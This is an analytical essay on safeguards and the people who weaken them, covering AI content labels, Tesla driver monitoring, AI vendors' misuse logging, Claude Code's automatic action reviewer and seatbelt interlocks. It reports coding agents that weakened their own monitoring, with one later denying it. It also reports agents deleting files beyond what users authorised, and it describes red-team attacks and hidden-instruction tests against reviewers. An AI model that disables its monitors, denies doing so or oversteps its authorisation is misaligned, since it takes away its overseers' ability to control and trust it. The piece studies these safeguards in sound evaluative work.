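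China has the most direct ban. Its rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, already forbade people to remove or hide the labels on AI-generated content. The labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 also forbid supplying tools or services for doing so. Like the Clean Air Act, the Chinese rules therefore cover both tampering and selling the means to tamper. However, the 2025 clause covers only "malicious" removal, so a seller can say that its customers just want a cleaner picture for a brochure, much as the Autopilot Buddy's maker said its device was for racetrack use.

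The same measures give users a lawful way to get content without a visible label. A user may ask the vendor for it, and the vendor may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling and it keeps a record of the recipient for at least six months. Honest customers then have no reason to visit a removal site, and investigators can start from the recipient's name.

Newer laws put more of the duty on platforms. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic media, and services that help create such media may not let users remove or suppress the labels. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires vendors to mark AI-generated content but has no similar ban on selling removal tools.

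Some removal needs no market, because platforms often strip the hidden data when someone uploads a file. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video carrying a standard provenance record to eight large platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything, in a notice tucked into the description. California's AB 853 was signed that same month. Starting in January 2027, it will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping such data where keeping it is technically feasible. It will also bar sites that host AI models from knowingly offering generators that fail to add the disclosures state law requires. Hosting sites will then answer for what other people publish there, a responsibility that the court in the eBay case refused to place on a marketplace.

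## Does monitoring hold up better than confirmations?

Monitoring can work without interrupting anyone, so tired users have no prompts to approve without reading. In that respect it holds up better than confirmations. But someone has to keep the sensor working, store the record and act on alarms, and that person usually works for the user or the vendor. In June 2026 Anthropic made monitoring a condition of using its strongest models, then relaxed that condition less than three months later, after large customers objected.

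### Watching the driver

Carmakers have two ways to check that a driver supervising a system like Autopilot is paying attention. The older one is a sensor that detects the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight like the Autopilot Buddy can produce the same force as a hand. The other is a cabin camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes, which comes much closer to measuring attention but needs a clear view. Both mostly leave an attentive driver alone, whereas a confirmation interrupts every user, careful or not.

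In October 2023 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began a series of meetings with Tesla about Autopilot's controls, according to a later letter from the agency (NHTSA, 2024). On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of every car with the system, about two million. In the filing, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla conceded that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, a news site about the company, the update added checks when drivers used automatic steering off the motorway or approached traffic lights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the feature for a time.

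NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. In April 2024 it closed the investigation behind the recall and opened a review of the remedy. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises that investigation, which covered crashes, human behaviour and the technology for keeping drivers engaged. NBC DFW reported that the investigation had linked Autopilot's safety problems to at least 467 collisions and 14 deaths since January 2018, and that at least 20 more cars thought to be using Autopilot had crashed since the recall. Without knowing how far the updated cars drove, we can't tell from those 20 crashes whether the update helped.

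The regulator's own test is better evidence. With the camera covered, its investigators were "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The Associated Press (2024) reported that Tesla also told the agency that owners could choose whether to accept parts of the remedy and that drivers could reverse parts of it. Those parts were therefore left up to drivers and the carmaker, even though Tesla had formally reported a safety defect.

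Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do the least it could. The test shows that one important part of the monitoring was no stronger when the camera couldn't see, but it can't establish Tesla's motives. The regulator could find out how the monitoring behaved because it had cars to test and could fine Tesla up to $135.8 million for failing to answer its questions.

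Other carmakers did little better. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards in these systems. Of 14 systems from nine carmakers, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek (2024). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International explained, while the institute was preparing the ratings, that a system must check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it to earn a good rating. The system must also escalate its alerts and have an emergency procedure for a driver who doesn't respond.

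Tesla's two systems scored poorly on five of the seven factors, according to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*, although both ran pre-recall software. Even the only system rated acceptable got just a marginal score for driver monitoring.

In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the institute's president, David Harkey, found it encouraging that at least one system had done well in each category. This meant the fixes already existed, he said, and some might need only a software update. But if the fixes were that easy, most carmakers had not thought them worth making, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that vendors will strengthen monitoring unprompted. However, some of the systems may have been designed before the institute settled its criteria, since cars take years to develop.

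Buyers give carmakers little reason to be strict. IIHS found that most drivers always leave features like automatic emergency braking on, because they notice them only when a danger arises. Driver monitoring has to interrupt drivers more often, because their attention wanders far more often than they nearly crash. The institute also found little evidence that automated steering of this kind prevents crashes, so its main benefit to the driver is convenience, which each warning reduces.

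### Keeping a copy of every request

AI companies watch for misuse by keeping customers' prompts and the models' responses. When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its cloud service, looks for recurring signs of abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. AI models review the sample by default, and authorised employees review it further where necessary. The employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access.

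The person typing doesn't notice any of this, but the customer's lawyers and security staff do. Some customers handle highly confidential data, and Microsoft acknowledges that others have no right to let an outside company store and read their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. A company that lets a new vendor store such data may have to notify all its own customers and amend its contracts. Firms also have trade secrets to protect, and European data-protection law limits what they may do with personal data.

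These objections differ from a developer's impatience with confirmation prompts. A hospital that refuses to let an AI company keep its records is protecting its patients, who are also third parties. Keeping records can therefore protect some third parties at the expense of others, and a customer who asks for an exemption isn't necessarily trying to avoid scrutiny.

OpenAI offers approved customers two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps nearly all of their content out of the logs. Zero Data Retention does the same and also stops some features from storing conversations for later use. In return, customers are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Under any setting, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them manually.

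Microsoft's access rules let only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme apply for an exemption from human review, which presumably favours large customers. Once Microsoft approves an exemption, it no longer stores the customer's prompts for human review, though automated checks may continue as requests arrive. If these checks find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft has warned that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, so by its own account the exemption reduces safety somewhat.

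### Anthropic's retention rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required every customer to let it keep prompts and responses for 30 days, including businesses with a zero-retention agreement for its other models. Anthropic argued that a skilled attacker can divide an operation into requests that each look harmless and spread them over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation of this sort against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

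Customers could not easily use Fable 5 without accepting the retention rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, blocked requests to the model unless the customer had explicitly agreed to share data with the model's provider. Microsoft left the model off in its office software until a customer's administrator opted in. But customers could avoid the model altogether. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers at the time.

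The rule barely inconvenienced the person at the keyboard, so *c* from the first section was close to zero. The vendor's lost revenue, *m*, was the problem. One annoyed developer has little influence on Anthropic, but a bank's security department can stop thousands of employees from using a model.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep zero retention for its most capable models and was testing a way to look for patterns without its staff reading anything. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's policy directly with Anthropic's. Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to replace its own rule, and promised eligible customers zero retention until the new system was ready.

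*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to customers' objections and noted that it followed OpenAI's move. The timing is interesting because there is hardly any evidence of one vendor relaxing confirmations soon after a rival did. But Anthropic says it designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, which it could hardly have done in the 13 days between the two moves. Customers' complaints probably started the change, and OpenAI's announcement may have sped it up.

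The 30-day minimum remains the default for the six models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, though Anthropic can withdraw this option, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic. Individual subscribers don't have this option. Anthropic said in June that the new policy didn't affect them because the company already kept their conversations.

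OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for a specific customer's exemption, after written notice, and can keep and read flagged content if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### The customer gets the alarm

The replacement entered public beta in November. A customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and an automated system analyses them across sessions. If the system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a case file that the customer's security team can retrieve. The file contains no prompts or responses. According to Pogorelec, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

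For companies that previously had zero retention, this should be safer as well as more convenient. Their old protection checked each request separately, while the new one can connect requests. It should also find cases where an agent goes beyond what its user intended, such as breaking into an internal database. Customers have good reason to want alerts about those cases, or about a thief using their credentials.

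The design works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a company that makes money from spam or fraud would receive the warning about its own conduct. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a case. OpenAI's version sends the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI the category and severity, which gives OpenAI some basis for cutting off an account. But its staff can't check whether the alert was false unless the customer agrees to share the conversation. A legitimate security firm could therefore have its account restricted over ordinary work and need to disclose some of that work to appeal.

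### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Customer confidentiality doesn't prevent an AI company from monitoring its own staff's use of AI. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that another AI model read each session after it ended, including the agent's internal reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI, which was both user and vendor, wanted this safeguard.

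In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken this kind of internal monitoring. One agent later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both cases occurred during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not count them among its most severe incidents. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent in finishing their work, but it had no satisfying explanation, and the cause was still unknown when Zorz (2026) covered the disclosure in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

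With the other safeguards, a driver, a gambler or a developer with a deadline wanted relief from some burden. In these two cases, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody asked the agents to remove anything. An agent that treats a safeguard as an obstacle to its task can work against it even when the user and the vendor both want to keep it. Two cases are little evidence of how often this happens, particularly since a monitor is less likely to record the times when an agent successfully weakened it.

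This also makes it harder to use flags to measure whether agents are improving. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaved less, but the count would also fall if Astra were better at escaping notice. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, which makes a real improvement more likely.

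### Who would notice if it stopped working?

| | Who notices the cost | Who can switch it off | How a failure comes to light | Who acts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation** | The user, at every prompt | The user | The harm, or a planted test | The user, before the action |
| **Driver monitoring** | The inattentive driver | The carmaker, and the owner in part | A crash or a regulator's test | The car, within seconds |
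| **Misuse monitoring by an AI company** | The customer's lawyers and security staff | The AI company, at an approved customer's request | An investigation, often by outsiders | The AI company or the customer |
| **Monitoring of a company's own agents** | The staff who run it | The company and, in two cases, its agents | Another record of what the agent did | Reviewers, usually afterwards |

Monitoring's main advantage is that it is harder for users to switch off. A developer can turn on bypass mode in seconds, but has to apply and be approved for an exemption from misuse monitoring. Monitoring's main weakness is that it can fail without anyone noticing. Users notice when a prompt stops appearing, even if they are glad of it. But a monitor that has stopped recording raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor when the agent behaves perfectly. Somebody has to plant misbehaviour from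 time to time to tell the two apart.

Monitoring doesn't abolish approval fatigue either, since someone has to read the alarms. In an invented example, an AI company scans a million sessions a day, 100 of them dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewers get 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 105 people working eight-hour days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce the team to about 11 people, and about one alarm in 12 would be real.

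Those reviewers would still be better placed than the developer with a hundred prompts, because reading alarms is their job, they aren't waiting for the task to finish, and a second automated check can sort the cases before they see them. But a company can save money by leaving the queue unread and still truthfully say that it monitors everything.

Monitoring also often comes too late. At PocketOS, the data would already have been gone by the time anyone reviewed the session. But the operation against 50 organisations ran over many sessions, so an alarm after the first few could still have protected most of the targets.

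## When is removing the safeguard an improvement?

Removing a safeguard can be an improvement when it stops almost no harm but takes up its users' time every day, especially if something better replaces it. Monitoring, for example, often detects harm after it has happened, and a tired user approves an action even when asked to confirm it first.

The best-documented case is Claude Code. In March 2026 Anthropic offered its automatic reviewer as an optional preview to customers on its Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code on any plan.

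### What the reviewer checks

When the agent wants to act, Claude Code first looks for a rule the user has written to allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, work as before. But Claude Code suspends the very broad rules that nearly half of command-line users had written, because the reviewer would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands. It restores them when the user leaves this mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

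Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder without review. Developers normally keep earlier versions of those files, so they can inspect a bad edit and undo it. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes the filter runs, but if the filter flags it, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

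The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. The agent might otherwise persuade the reviewer that the user had already approved something, and command output can contain instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Without this material, though, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

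In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received explanations and output. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user has to approve actions again. An occasional false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting the user.

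### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published test results for both stages in March.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from a set of 10,000 actions that agents performed for Anthropic employees. The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40. But it examines only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can't catch one the filter missed. Adding it could therefore only raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged.

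The 17 percent comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The collection leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It called the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

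The later experiment with paid testers suggests that careful readers are rare. In that experiment, keeping confirmations in addition to the reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Confirmations might help more when a command is less obviously dangerous and the user knows something about the project that the reviewer doesn't.

### Harm in real sessions

To compare the two safeguards in ordinary use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4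 percent of those with the reviewer. The rate was lower with the reviewer at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 with the reviewer, perhaps because agents do more when nobody interrupts them. Then about six manual sessions and seven reviewed ones would contain serious harm, and the reviewer's advantage would disappear. If the systems flagged reviewed sessions less often than manual ones, the reviewer's advantage would be larger than it appears here. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

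Users also chose their own mode, since the reviewer was still optional. Anthropic had advised them to keep checking high-stakes work themselves. Anyone who followed that advice would have put the riskiest sessions in the manual group, which would then contain more serious harm even if the two safeguards worked equally well. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison is encouraging, but a trial that randomly assigned users to a safeguard would be much more convincing.

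### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but now missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

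Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic cautions that these aren't the miss rates in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. The result on the unseen attacks matters more, because Anthropic couldn't have tailored its changes to them.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could make an agent do something harmful, such as leaking data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with the reviewer on. But only about one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the result is little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

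### When nobody has stated the limits

The reviewer did much worse in an independent evaluation. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted targets or the risk unclear. The requests covered four routine jobs, such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with what the user had authorised. Overall, 81 percent of the actions that exceeded this authorisation went through.

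More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer never receives. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Of the 160 actions the reviewer did receive, it missed 70.3 percent of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues explain that their 81 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose tasks where permission was hard to judge. Someone had already considered Anthropic's 52 actions wrong, and the commands in its August experiment were plainly dangerous. A reviewer that is good at stopping an agent from erasing a disk can still misjudge whose files the agent may delete.

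In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of three agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex missed 93 percent of overreaching actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80 percent. The Claude Code sample was small and its reviewer's decisions were unstable, with the same 24 actions producing 10 misses in one repeat and 16 in another.

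Of the 143 overreaching actions by the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent tried to delete someone else's files, and the reviewer approved.

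Once the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8 percent of the same actions, down from 67 percent in a repeat with the original wording. It also blocked 2 percent of the permitted actions, down from 42 percent. When the agents redid the tasks with these rules, none attempted any overreach in 384 runs. The rules came from the answer key, so they were more complete than anything a busy user would write. But much of what looked like poor judgement in these tests was due to missing information.

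A person might have done better, because the user often knows whose files are whose. Neither study tested people on these tasks, so they can't show whether confirmations would have caught more. The user's knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt. One question about which files to delete would probably help more than 100 requests for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the automatic mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users can state a boundary such as "don't push" (don't upload the code), and the reviewer will enforce it, but Claude Code can lose the boundary when it condenses a long conversation.

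Agents seldom make up for the missing information by being cautious. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 incomplete or fully specified instructions with confirmations switched off. In 56 to 68 percent of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. Agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems.

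Even a complete instruction may not be enough, because a command's text can hide its effects from an AI reviewer as well as from a person. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and shows an AI reviewer what changed. On tasks with harm hidden in the project's tools, this reviewer blocked 84.3 percent of harmful commands and 1 percent of matching harmless ones. Without the report of changes, the same model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless ones. The sealed copy has no internet access because the method can't undo an action that reaches the outside world.

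### Limits that don't depend on judgement

Simon Willison would rather not depend on an AI model's judgement. When the reviewer came out in March, he wrote that he still wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on which files and network addresses they can reach. A sandbox applies the same limits every time, while an AI reviewer's decisions may vary or be swayed by a persuasive agent. He pointed out that the reviewer's default rules let an agent install the software packages that a project lists, so they would not have stopped an attack made through one such package that morning.

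In August, Willison accepted that the reviewer was better than constant prompts. But he described a package whose instructions tell the agent, before running tests, to download some files with a tool that secretly steals data. He couldn't see how any version of the reviewer would catch that. He proposed keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

The PocketOS accident supports his view. A sandbox that blocked the agent's access to the unrelated file containing the key, or to Railway's programming interface, would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to judge the command correctly.

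Sandboxes cause friction too. Anthropic calls them safe but hard to maintain, because users must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. A developer who has to change the settings five times a day may well allow everything. But if users combine a sandbox with the reviewer, the sandbox only has to prevent the worst outcomes, so there are fewer settings to adjust.

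### The worked example again

In the invented example from the first section, an agent with no safeguard would cause an expected loss of 100 dollars a day, of which third parties would bear 87.50. The developer's 100 daily confirmations cost the user and vendor 18.67 dollars.

Suppose the reviewer replaces those confirmations and each false alarm takes a minute of the developer's time, worth one dollar. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, false alarms would cost 40 cents a day. This excludes the cost of running the second model, which Anthropic now pays on most individual and team plans.

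| Dollars per day | Loss avoided, user and vendor | Loss avoided, third parties | Cost to the pair | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmations, 50% caught** | 6.25 | 43.75 | 18.67 | 31.33 |
| **Confirmations, 13.6% caught** | 1.70 | 11.90 | 18.67 | −5.07 |
| **Reviewer, 89% caught** | 11.12 | 77.88 | 0.40 | 88.60 |
| **Reviewer, 46% caught, many false alarms** | 5.75 | 40.25 | 37.00 | 9.00 |

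At the testers' catch rate, confirmations prevent 13.60 dollars of loss and cost 18.67, so people would be better off overall without them. The reviewer prevents 89 dollars of loss. It also changes the incentives, because the user and vendor avoid 11.12 dollars of their own loss for 40 cents, so they would want to keep it even if they cared nothing about the students whose homework is in the database.

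The last row uses Yang and colleagues' results for Claude Code, where the reviewer caught 46 percent of overreach and blocked 37 percent of permitted actions. That row would apply only to a developer who spent the whole day on ambiguous tasks. Society still gains a little, but the pair pays 37 dollars to avoid losing 5.75, so it would want to remove the reviewer. If the reviewer caught 89 percent of overreach, the pair would want it removed at about 11 false alarms a day. Real users seem to get far fewer than that. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, only about 10 percent of sessions contained any block.

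### Who may waive a safeguard?

A net benefit to everyone doesn't settle whether the user and vendor were entitled to make the change, since nobody asked the students. The moral case for removing a useless safeguard rests on three premises:

1. People may waive a protection against harm to themselves.
2. They may not waive a protection against harm to others.
3. A useless protection gives those others nothing, so its removal takes nothing from them.

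Most people accept that adults may take risks with their own property. The main reason for doubt is that they may later regret it. When someone first starts an interactive Claude Code session in bypass mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software saves the answer and doesn't ask again. Someone may accept while working on a toy project and months later give the agent access to a company's database.

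Regret alone doesn't invalidate a waiver. A traveller who declines insurance and loses a suitcase will regret it, but the choice was still theirs. Regret matters more when people didn't understand the risk, or decided in a state of mind they would later disown, as the gambler did on Friday night. Limiting a waiver to a single project would answer much of this objection, because the user would have to decide again when the stakes changed. An employee may also be waiving the employer's protection, which they have no right to do without permission. This is why administrators can disable bypass mode.

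Taken literally, the ban on waiving other people's protection is too strict. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, so the ban would rule out cars. A rule that people may not expose others to a risk those others would have good reason to reject is easier to defend. The students might accept slightly weaker protection in return for a cheaper course platform. The rental firms could bargain with PocketOS over backups, but the customers waiting at their counters could not. The user's acceptance of responsibility also does little for those customers unless the user can afford to pay for the damage.

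A safeguard can also harm third parties through false alarms. If an agent is repairing a hospital's booking system and the reviewer blocks the right command, patients have to wait. A reviewer can also catch nearly every harmful action by blocking nearly everything. When Yang and colleagues put a stronger model into Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had refused all 197 requests for a second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. Keeping or tightening a safeguard therefore does not always protect other people.

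Safeguards also burden some users far more than others. A confirmation that takes most developers 10 seconds might take a minute for someone who uses a screen reader or controls the computer by voice. At 100 prompts a day, that person would lose an hour and 40 minutes, worth 100 dollars in the example, compared with 16.67 dollars for most developers. For someone with a repetitive strain injury, each extra click may hurt. These users have a strong claim to relief, but the students have done nothing to lose their protection. An automatic reviewer can help these users and still protect the students because it takes so little of the user's time, while a bypass mode helps the users by removing the students' protection.

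A useless protection gives others nothing, but confirmations aren't completely useless. In the example, a catch rate of 13.6 percent still saves third parties $11.90 a day. They bear none of the friction, so they would want to keep the prompts even if the catch rate were 1 percent. Removing the prompts without replacing them would gain the user and vendor $16.97 a day and lose third parties $11.90, for a net gain of $5.07. The user and vendor could compensate third parties in full and still come out ahead, but nothing makes them do so.

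Replacing the safeguard with the reviewer largely avoids this conflict. The expected loss that third parties avoid rises from $11.90 to $77.88 a day, and the user and vendor gain too. An action that a careful user would have stopped could still harm a particular person, but nobody can know in advance who that will be, so anyone who might be affected has good reason to prefer the reviewer. The argument therefore supports Anthropic's change much better than bypass mode, provided that the reviewer does catch more in ordinary work.

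A vendor can also make a safeguard ineffective and then give that as a reason to remove it. People catch little with permission prompts, partly because the prompts come so often and show the command without its consequences. The fullest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested helped people catch far more but took them twice as long. That delay would be intolerable 100 times a day but perhaps not five times. A vendor that wants to drop a safeguard because it catches little should first show that a better version wouldn't be worth the extra time and effort.

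The vendor also controls the replacement. In March the reviewer's default rules blocked an agent from uploading changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared official version of the code. Anthropic has since allowed these uploads by default, though the reviewer still checks their content, and has added many new blocks for other actions. The reviewer may well be stricter overall than it was in March, but the students can't check this, and replacing their old protection makes sense only as long as the new one keeps working better.

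## What happens when the law requires a safeguard that its users dislike?

Users can still reject a safeguard that the law stops vendors from dropping. In August 1973 the United States began to require cars that would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Belt use at least doubled. About a year later Congress banned the requirement, and the rule that replaced it had no measurable effect.

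### The car that would not start

New American cars had come with seat belts since the late 1960s, but only 12 to 15 percent of people wore them. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, wanted air bags or belts that fastened themselves. Since neither was ready, it accepted a flashing light and a buzzer from 1972, then required the ignition interlock as another stopgap. The National Academies later called people's resistance "hardly surprising". No law required anyone to wear a belt, many motorists found the belts clumsy, and the sensors that detected a person in the seat were unreliable.

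Drivers had silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt permanently fastened. The interlock therefore let the engine start only if someone sat down first and then pulled out or fastened the belt. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review requested by Congress, gives two measurements of belt use. In six urban areas, observers saw a belt on 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars and 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. A survey in 19 cities put the figures at 67 and 28 percent.

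Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, followed the 19 cities month by month and found that the effect then shrank. In February 1974, 64 percent of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore both a lap and a shoulder belt, but by November only 41 percent did. In telephone interviews, 33 percent of drivers said that someone had defeated the interlock in their car, and another 13 percent said they got round it at least some of the time. The remaining 54 percent is consistent with observations at the end of the year, when 51 percent wore at least one belt. Laws against selling defeat devices would hardly have helped, because most of these drivers needed no product, and men usually said they had defeated the interlock themselves.

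Many drivers had practical reasons to object. Only 31 percent called the shoulder belt comfortable. The interlock had malfunctioned for 19 percent, most often by preventing the car from starting even with the belt fastened, and about half of those drivers were still driving with the fault.

The interlock was still working better than the buzzer when Congress ended the requirement. At the end of 1974, 51 percent of people in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had the buzzer. Some of that gap may have come from the belts themselves, since the 1974 design joined the lap and shoulder straps permanently. The interlock failed politically because drivers disliked it. Of the drivers interviewed, 59 percent had an unfavourable impression of it, as did 41 percent of those who usually wore both belts. After motorists complained to their representatives,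 Congress forbade NHTSA to require an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

From February 1975, new cars needed only a warning light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for that duration. When researchers fitted reminders to 818 rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder. A later government survey found belt use of 29.2 percent in 1974 cars and 21.1 percent in 1976 cars, according to Automotive Fleet, so by then little of the interlock's effect remained.

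### What the rental cars hid

NHTSA had tested the interlock before requiring it, but in rental cars. For *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, Cohen and Brown (1973) fitted cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn. A counter in each car recorded how often the driver started the engine and pulled out the belt. Renters used a belt on 23 percent of trips with no warning, 51 percent with a buzzer, 49 percent with a buzzer that checked the order of events, and 56 percent with the interlock.

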